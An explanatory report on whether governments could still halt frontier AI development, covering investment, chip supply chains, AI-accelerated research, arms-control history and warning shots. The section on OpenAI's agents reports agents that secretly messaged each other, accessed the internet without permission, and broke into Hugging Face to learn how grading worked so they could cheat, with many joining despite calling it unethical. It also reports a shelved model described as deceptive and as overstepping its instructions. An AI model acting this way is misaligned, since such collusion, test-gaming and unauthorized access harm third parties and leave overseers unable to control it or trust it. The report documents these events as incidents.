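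### Could the boom be restarted?

Dependence on investment could also make a halt hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the forum writer wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on long-run improvement in chips and a short-run surge of investment. That surge depends on momentum and the mood of the market, so a pause would probably end it, and restarting would be difficult. Wolajacy considers this a reason not to pause because, in the writer's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

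The bond market offers some evidence that investors are nervous. By late October 2026, companies had raised more than $300 billion for AI that year by selling investment-grade bonds, about three times the total for 2025, according to the South Korean news report *US corporate bond issuance hits a record on AI investment* (Jeong, 2026). AI-related borrowers paid about 1.15 percentage points more in interest than the US government, compared with 0.78 for the average American company with a good credit rating. But one fund manager said the higher cost was not holding back borrowing.

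The AI researcher Katja Grace disagrees that a halt would be hard to undo. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she considers the risk of a very long stop low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do so much for them. Her view fits the history so far, since AI research recovered from funding collapses in the 1970s and around 1990, though it took years each time. Researchers who spent a halt working on products and safety, as in Irving's plan, could also return to frontier work fairly quickly. A government that wanted to restart could pay for the chips itself.

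If wolajacy is right that even a six-month pause would end the investment boom, a halt might be easier to maintain than the models of cheating suggest. In Gan's model, the time to respond to a breakout shrinks because new chips keep arriving, and it would shrink more slowly if investors stopped paying for them. But a halt would be harder to begin, since investors who expect a six-month pause to end the boom have reason to fight it as hard as a permanent ban.

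The boom could also end without a halt. Investors would then have written off much of the value of future models, so a halt would cost them less. A government might still refuse to stop development if it saw reviving AI investment as the way out of the slump.

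## What signs would show that a halt is out of reach?

A crash in AI shares would be obvious, but other changes that could put a halt out of reach would be harder to notice. People who have designed or modelled agreements to restrain AI have named several developments that could defeat one. Most of these people want governments to act soon, which is a reason to check how close each development is.

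| Marker | Who raised it | What it would prevent | How to measure it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university's computers can train a dangerous model | Alexander | Finding cheats | Compute needed to reach a given ability | Not reached, but the requirement keeps falling |
| Many countries can make advanced AI chips | Scher and colleagues | Tracking chips | Each country's share of chips, memory and chipmaking machines | A few companies still dominate |
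| AI research outruns negotiation | Scher and colleagues | Agreeing in time | Speed of progress compared with the past | About double at Anthropic |
| Someone publishes or steals a model that can do AI research | Barnett | Knowing whom to watch | Tests of open-weight models, reports of theft | Probably not reached |
| Rivals are too close to answer a breakout | Gan | Deterring cheats | The gap in ability and in compute | A gap of months in ability |
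| Governments run the leading projects in secret | Scher and colleagues | Knowing what to inspect | Intelligence on sites, chips and staff | Companies run the leading known projects |

All six concern whether governments could reach, verify or enforce an agreement, and none would show that a halt had become politically impossible. A sign of that might be a government that believed in the danger and had a workable treaty to sign, but refused because of the economic damage. No government has yet been in that position.

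### Training on a university's computers

For Scott Alexander, the sign would be that people can train a dangerous AI on "academic-grade hardware". He writes in *Introducing Plan A* that "trustless deals become impossible" after that, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. A trustless deal is one that works even if each side expects the other to cheat. He thinks governments could easily slow progress toward that point, but that stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

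Alexander wants a deal to achieve its purpose before "a few decades" have passed, but the deadline could come sooner. Suppose academic-grade hardware means 16 H100 chips, the most that the treaty draft allows outside monitored sites. In 90 days, they can perform about 5 × 10^22 operations, or 1/2,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a 90-day run on 16 chips could match the larger run after a little over three years. If it falls threefold a year, that would take about seven years. If a dangerous model would take a thousand times more compute than the larger run today, the wait would be about six years at the faster rate or 13 at the slower one. Alexander's estimate of decades therefore depends on governments slowing the search for better algorithms, as Plan A would, or on the search slowing by itself.

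### Who makes the chips

An AI chip needs a designer, a factory and high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers so the processor can read it quickly. Factories that make the most advanced chips need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

| Stage | Main companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and a few others | Huawei designs its own chips |
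| EUV machines | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller | Cannot buy them |
| Contract chipmaking, by revenue | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% | SMIC has 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | No Chinese company makes it in volume |

The revenue shares are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from the research firm TrendForce. TSMC's share was a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), so contract chipmaking as a whole has become more concentrated. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in one quarter. But these figures include chips for phones, cars and other products. TSMC's share of the most advanced processors is around 90%.

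China is catching up faster in some parts of the chip supply chain than in others. Huawei has moved the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to the Russian trade report *Huawei speeds up the release of powerful AI chips* (Otkrytye Sistemy, 2026), but the Ascend 960 line will still trail Nvidia's best chips (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*). Memory is a harder problem. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei sells chips with its own high-bandwidth memory but has not named the manufacturer.

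China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had seven times as much revenue in the third quarter as a year earlier. Its chief executive credited higher prices during a shortage as well as increased production, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. CXMT therefore has more money to develop advanced memory, but the higher revenue doesn't show that the company can make it.

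If China joined a halt, chip production would still be a bottleneck even if China made all its own chips. Alexander counts Huawei and SMIC among the few companies that Washington and Beijing could order to supply only licensed customers. But the United States would lose a way to check on China. It can now trace many of China's chips through the records of Nvidia and TSMC. If the supply chain were all Chinese, it would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

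Joint control would fail if other countries could make advanced chips, or if Huawei sold them abroad without tracking them. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. New producers are unlikely to appear without warning, since an advanced chip factory costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Automated AI research could leave governments too little time to negotiate. The best evidence about its speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks and concluded that it was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that rate held, Anthropic would make as much progress during two years of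 treaty talks as it used to make in four years.

METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

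Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

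speed of discovery = √(labour × experimental compute)

If compute stays the same, researchers need four to nine times as much labour to discover algorithms two to three times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the increase needed by now is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median answer was fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat too high.

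The companies' own reports suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at directing it. In one Anthropic test, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. In May 2025, it made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic also found that its best model suggested a better next step in 64% of 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

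OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. But according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities and had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

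### Disagreement about dates

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's findings led many people to expect automation sooner, but the dates they predict still differ by years.

| Source | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, extending the current acceleration | Superintelligence | By about November 2027 |
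| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's research, then does nearly all of it | Mid-2027, then the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's goal | An automated researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Experts cited by Scher and colleagues in 2025 | AI automates AI research | Median dates from 2028 to 2033 |

Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and Todd's also assumes that a short trend will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation sooner but doesn't think an intelligence explosion is inevitable. The doubling so far rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would hold AI researchers back, but a shortage could still hold them back later. A halt would be easier if new algorithms also need ever larger training runs, because governments can limit those runs more easily than they can limit ideas.

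The point at which a model can do a large part of AI development may matter more for a halt than the later arrival of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors would then have to monitor how the model is used as well as how models are trained, so a halt that left every existing model freely available would no longer be enough.

It may be unclear when a halt has moved out of reach. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly a doubling of speed that AI could plausibly explain. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who read the policy alongside METR's findings, thinks the company has already met it. METR staff add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that models' AI R&D capabilities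 are getting harder to measure.

### Released weights, close rivals and secret projects

If Claude Mythos 5.2 can't automate AI research, the best open-weight models probably can't either, since they trail closed models by months. But once a closed model can do it, anyone might be able to download a similar one soon afterwards.

Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, but the United States has a large lead in compute. In Gan's model, the agreement never starts if compute is equal, so an increase in Chinese chip production could be a stronger sign that a halt is out of reach than another strong Chinese model.

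Secret government projects are the hardest marker to measure. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large ones probably did not exist yet. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to plan for high-security computing sites, which could eventually house one. Outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs, such as chips missing from sales records, unexplained electricity use or well-known researchers who stop publishing. A government that missed these signs could learn of its rival's progress too late to negotiate. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts there disagreed about how likely extreme scenarios were.

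### Which changes could governments undo?

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step. Discoveries are nearly as hard to undo, because researchers cannot unlearn a cheaper way to train a model. A company can, however, keep such a method secret for a while.

Governments could reverse the other changes, but they would have to give something up. They could declare their secret sites when they signed an agreement, although each would have to convince the other that it had declared them all. They could cap chip production to give themselves more time to respond to a breakout. They could also dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues write that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Their treaty draft doesn't require this, because they want people to be able to keep using today's AI.

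Automated research also stops if someone turns off the chips. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the newest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and Astra's use of chips for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. But work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A halt that covered only the most dangerous models could shift research to other models in the same way.

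Only the publication or theft of a model happens on a particular day. The other signs are matters of degree, though Alexander describes his as a threshold. Gradual change gives governments some warning, but it also lets them put off a decision because no single month looks like the last chance.

No single marker in the table would clearly make a halt impossible. Cheap training comes closest, but even then governments could try to monitor small computers, though this would greatly reduce privacy. Someone who downloads a model that can do AI research still needs chips to run its experiments. Fast research leaves too little time for a slow treaty, but two frightened governments could order their companies to stop within days and work out the inspections afterwards.

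Some combinations of conditions would make a halt much harder. If a capable research model were public and cheap hardware were enough to build on it, nobody could list all the people a halt had to bind. If a government ran a secret project on chips made entirely domestically, its rival would have neither sales records nor a known site to inspect. And if two nearly equal countries both had rapid automated research, an emergency stop might collapse before inspectors arrived, because neither could safely wait to find out whether the other had stopped.

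Automated research could also bring about several of the other changes sooner. AI systems doing research could find algorithms that make training cheaper and help a secret project catch up with fewer people. As of December 2026, automated research has advanced further than any of the other signs, and outsiders depend on the companies for most of the evidence.

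## Have arms races been stopped midway before?

Governments have tried several times to limit a weapon while still racing to build it. Four of those attempts are closely relevant to AI, but they are not a representative sample, because states have usually armed without agreed limits.

| Attempt | Main parties | State of the race | What it covered | How to check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
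| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, Soviet Union | One side had a few atomic bombs | All nuclear weapons | International control and inspection | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five naval powers | Large fleets, with more ships under construction | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and newspapers | Lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Missile agreements, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Over 1,000 long-range missiles each | Missile launchers and missile defences | Mostly satellites | Five years for launchers, 30 for defences |
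| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Most countries, eventually | The United States had given up its weapons | All biological weapons | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated |

### Why governments refuse inspectors

Arms control agreements are rare partly because each side expects the other to cheat in secret. A government could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments refuse because inspectors who can find forbidden weapons can also find weaknesses, such as a poorly defended base.

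In their model, an agreement requires inspections that are likely enough to catch violations to deter cheating. But the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather use the information to attack or outbuild its rival. Suppose it takes a 60% chance of detection to deter cheating. An agreement is possible if the inspected country can safely allow enough access for a 70% chance, but not if it can safely allow only enough for 40%.

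The model implies that if inspections revealed whether a country was complying and nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The other side would discover any violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This may not hold for an AI halt, because a country that has stopped development needs time to restart.

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A government that kept inspectors out of an AI data centre might likewise be protecting something other than a forbidden training run.

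### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb while it was the only country that had one. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June. An international authority would control all potentially dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and destroy its existing ones once the authority was established.

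The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should go first. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. If the Americans then withdrew, they would have learned Soviet secrets and given up very little. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months, leaving the methods of checking to be worked out later.

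In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The deadlocked talks continued until November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Scientists advising the negotiators found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible, but declined to judge whether it was politically possible. Wu criticises the American side for relying too heavily on its technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed. People who design AI agreements could make the same mistake, since a country can accept that a plan would work and still object to the order of its steps.

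Many American officials also worried little about a race, because they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the necessary industry and uranium. But two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even with better policymaking, because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the arms race alone made an agreement impossible. The plan is also evidence that a radical idea can quickly become official policy, since Baruch presented it less than a year after Hiroshima. But support for it was shallow, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given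 up hope of agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda.

### The battleship holiday

The Washington Naval Treaty came closer to a halt than any of the other successful agreements. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to abandon their programmes for building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, with a few exceptions, to start no new capital ships for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 included a promise to continue this pause until the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

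The Washington treaty also set permanent ceilings on capital ships (FCDO, 1924). The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

To get down to these limits, the countries had to scrap over 1.6 million tons of ships, nearly as much as the 1.7 million they could keep, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a presentation by naval hobbyists. They also had to bargain over ships that were close to completion. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*, so the Americans finished two ships that were more than 90% complete and the British got permission to build two new ones, according to Naval Gazing (2018). AI companies could make similar demands about models that are almost trained.

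Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because a race would have been expensive. Its naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet, making it less of a threat in the Pacific (both reasons are from the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). A country that is behind may accept limits that keep it behind if it expects the gap to widen without them. China's view of an AI halt could depend on whether it thought it was catching up.

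The treaty needed no inspectors because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and the British navy was confident that it would hear about any new one. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they thought nobody could distinguish the military industry from the civilian one. Inspectors had managed to do so in Germany after the First World War, but Britain would not accept them at home. They would have revealed military stocks so low that France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

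Coe and Vaynman mention a cruder solution that nobody adopted, which was to ban all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that inspectors would not have to tell them apart. A limit on every large AI training run would likewise spare inspectors from having to determine each run's purpose. In both cases, civilians would lose the benefits of the banned technology.

The rivalry moved to other ships. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies competed by building cruisers of the largest permitted size. It also capped aircraft carriers, but navies had few of them and could build many more before reaching the cap. According to a U.S. Navy history, each country could convert two existing capital-ship hulls into carriers. Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. If governments limited only the size of AI training runs,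 companies would have a similar reason to invest in better algorithms.

The Washington Naval Treaty let any party end it after 1936 by giving two years' notice (HistoryCentral). Japan, no longer willing to accept a lower limit on its warships than Britain and the United States had, gave notice in December 1934.

### Satellites and missile limits

According to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, the Cuban missile crisis first pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards serious nuclear arms control. Talks on freezing their missile forces still failed in 1964, but a similar freeze succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which by then let each country count the other's missile silos without on-site inspections.

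The 1972 missile freeze between the United States and the Soviet Union is good evidence that delay doesn't always make an agreement harder, because the satellites used for checking improved faster than the weapons spread. But satellites may not fully explain why the freeze became possible. A freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union far behind, whereas by 1972 it had more land-based missiles than the United States.

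The 1972 agreements froze the number of missile launchers for five years and limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. Limiting defences made sense because a country that could block most incoming missiles might feel safe enough to attack first, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Neither promised to stop improving its missiles, and both went on fitting missiles with several warheads each.

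The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to share a motive to agree on arms control. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration wanted disarmament, stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union from the same treaty. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) adds that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China might like an AI halt for the same reason, since it would stop anyone else from overtaking them. That shared interest would make it easier for the two to agree but harder to recruit other countries.

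The limits on missile defence ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew in order to build defences against countries such as North Korea.

Satellites could not keep track of smaller missiles on mobile launchers. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning land-based intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, but later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections and a sensor at a missile factory, which could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. An AI agreement would need a similar way to measure a training run without exposing the algorithm.

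### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had no reliable inside account until 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992. Ken Alibek, another leader of the programme, later said he had believed that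 the Americans were cheating too.

The case is a warning against relying mainly on whistleblowers to police AI research. Despite its size, the Soviet programme stayed mostly hidden for about 15 years. Many of its workers did not know what the whole programme was for, and speaking out was far more dangerous than it would be in California. Speaking out might be just as dangerous in a secret Chinese laboratory. Iraq also hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

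Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose secrets about biodefence and commercial research. It was hard to design inspections that met both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements because biological work can take place in small laboratories that look like medical ones. Inspectors would need access to many sensitive places and might still miss a weapons programme.

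Even when a violation is detected, it may not be stopped. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute critical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiations (NIPP 2026, quoting the book *House of Cards*). The United States did accuse the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk in 1980, but the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. A slow response to a breakout from an AI halt could do much more harm.

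### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, but little agreement on what should replace the treaty.

The treaty had been weakening for years. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* points out that the treaty never covered short-range nuclear weapons or some of Russia's newer designs. Russia offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *How America's "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026).

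China's growing arsenal had made a two-country limit less attractive to Washington. This supports the lock-in argument's premise that more actors join a race over time. China's buildup also revived the quarrel over who should go first. President Trump said in November that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will cut 2,000 of his own.

On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it gave no timetable. In September a Kremlin spokesman had said that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday" because they would take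 so long (quoted in DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

New START's expiry is a poor sign for a new agreement about AI. Still, earlier arms control agreements helped the United States and Russia dismantle most of the nuclear weapons they had in the mid-1980s, although much of that reduction was due to the end of the Cold War.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

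The successful agreements were mostly caps that a few states accepted when each had something to lose by racing. None stopped research, and navies could still develop better guns, aircraft and submarines during the battleship holiday. A halt to frontier AI would have to stop general-purpose models from improving, so these cases are much better precedents for limits on chips and training runs than for limits on algorithms.

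Large data centres are a little like shipyards, because they take months to build and are hard to hide. But a battleship spent years under construction in plain view, while a company can train a model in about 90 days inside a building that also serves ordinary customers. In this respect AI is closer to the aircraft industry of the 1920s. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Negotiators could set a ratio for chips, as they did for warship tonnage, but compliance with a ratio for capabilities would be almost impossible to check.

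Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier to accept where civilian companies own the sites and keep few military secrets there. That describes many AI data centres today, although the companies would still worry about their models and algorithms. If armed forces moved secret work into the same buildings, inspections would become more dangerous for the host. Gan's model includes the resources used for monitoring but not this security risk, so the agreement in the example could fail before month 18.9.

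AI's commercial value makes it harder to limit than any of these weapons. A naval treaty saved governments money, and shipbuilders had few other customers for battleships. An AI halt would cost companies and investors the profits they expect from better models. Private developers would also have to obey a halt they had not negotiated, whereas in 1946 governments controlled nearly all nuclear work.

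Zaidi and Dafoe identify another difference between nuclear weapons and AI that may matter more. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to destroy an attacker even after being struck first, it gains little from building more. This made it easier for both superpowers to accept a ceiling in 1972. Nobody has found a similar point for AI, and each new model might bring a further advantage. If there is no such point, governments would need another reason to stop, such as fear of losing control of the AI.

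The small number of parties is more encouraging. Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake, and the United States and China would meet both conditions. Negotiations can also be quick. Delegates in Washington agreed in three months on naval limits that required no inspections, while talks on the 1987 missile treaty, which did require them, began in 1980. If AI research keeps accelerating, governments may have time only for an agreement without inspections. They could start with the large data centres that can already be identified from satellite images and chip sales records, but smaller sites would stay outside the agreement until the two sides agreed on what inspectors could see.

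## Could an AI disaster make a halt possible again?

Some people who expect competition to block a halt hope that a disaster would change governments' minds. They call such an event a warning shot, meaning an AI incident alarming enough to change policy but small enough to recover from. The boldest version of this hope is that a warning shot would work even after competitive lock-in, because governments that had refused to stop would finally see what they were risking. Three things would have to be true:

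1. People blame AI development for the disaster.
2. Governments still have the means to enforce a halt.
3. They have time to use those means before something worse happens.

A disaster blamed on AI could, at best, make governments willing to halt development. They would still need to find hidden chips and train inspectors, and the disaster itself would not slow work on the next model. Whether it could undo lock-in therefore depends on what caused the lock-in. If governments refuse to halt because investors and voters would punish them, a frightening enough disaster could change that within days. If they refuse because they can't check on their rivals, they will have the same problem after the disaster.

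Political will can make up for some missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most ways of verifying an AI agreement need years of development. But inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, as a government frightened by a disaster might. Inspections work only while inspectors know where to look, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat might combine several groups of about 5,000 chips in different places for one large training run.

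Fear also doesn't make states trust each other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a disaster that made two equal states more afraid of losing control could make a mutual pause possible. But unless the fear was extreme, each state would still race if it doubted that the other would stop.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The best test of these ideas so far began on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

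OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents, each a copy of a model working on one task, kept trying anyway. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

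In about five days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. They were trying to cheat. Many already had the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical but joined it anyway, though a few refused.

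The damage was small. The agents reached some private data and credentials, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models. OpenAI's delay in noticing was more worrying. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. By 11 July, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

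The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, or how OpenAI had investigated. The independent evidence is therefore much better on what the agents did than on why the company missed it.

### What changed afterwards

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
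|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act. |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow development. |
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the largest training run it had put on hold. |
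| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. |
| 12 September | Amodei called for the industry to slow down. |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. |

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold beyond the two-week pause, but according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the run less than six weeks after disclosing the attack. The new monitoring may matter more in the long run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign and said that pacing should mean labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

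Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice than endorsing an essay. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But cancelling a release doesn't stop development, and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

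The government moved more slowly. At first a White House official said only that Trump's technology adviser knew of OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that in mid-September senators also had a bill to ban superintelligence, but said that neither it nor the Senate's other AI safety bills were advancing. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had essentially no chance left of acting before the November elections.

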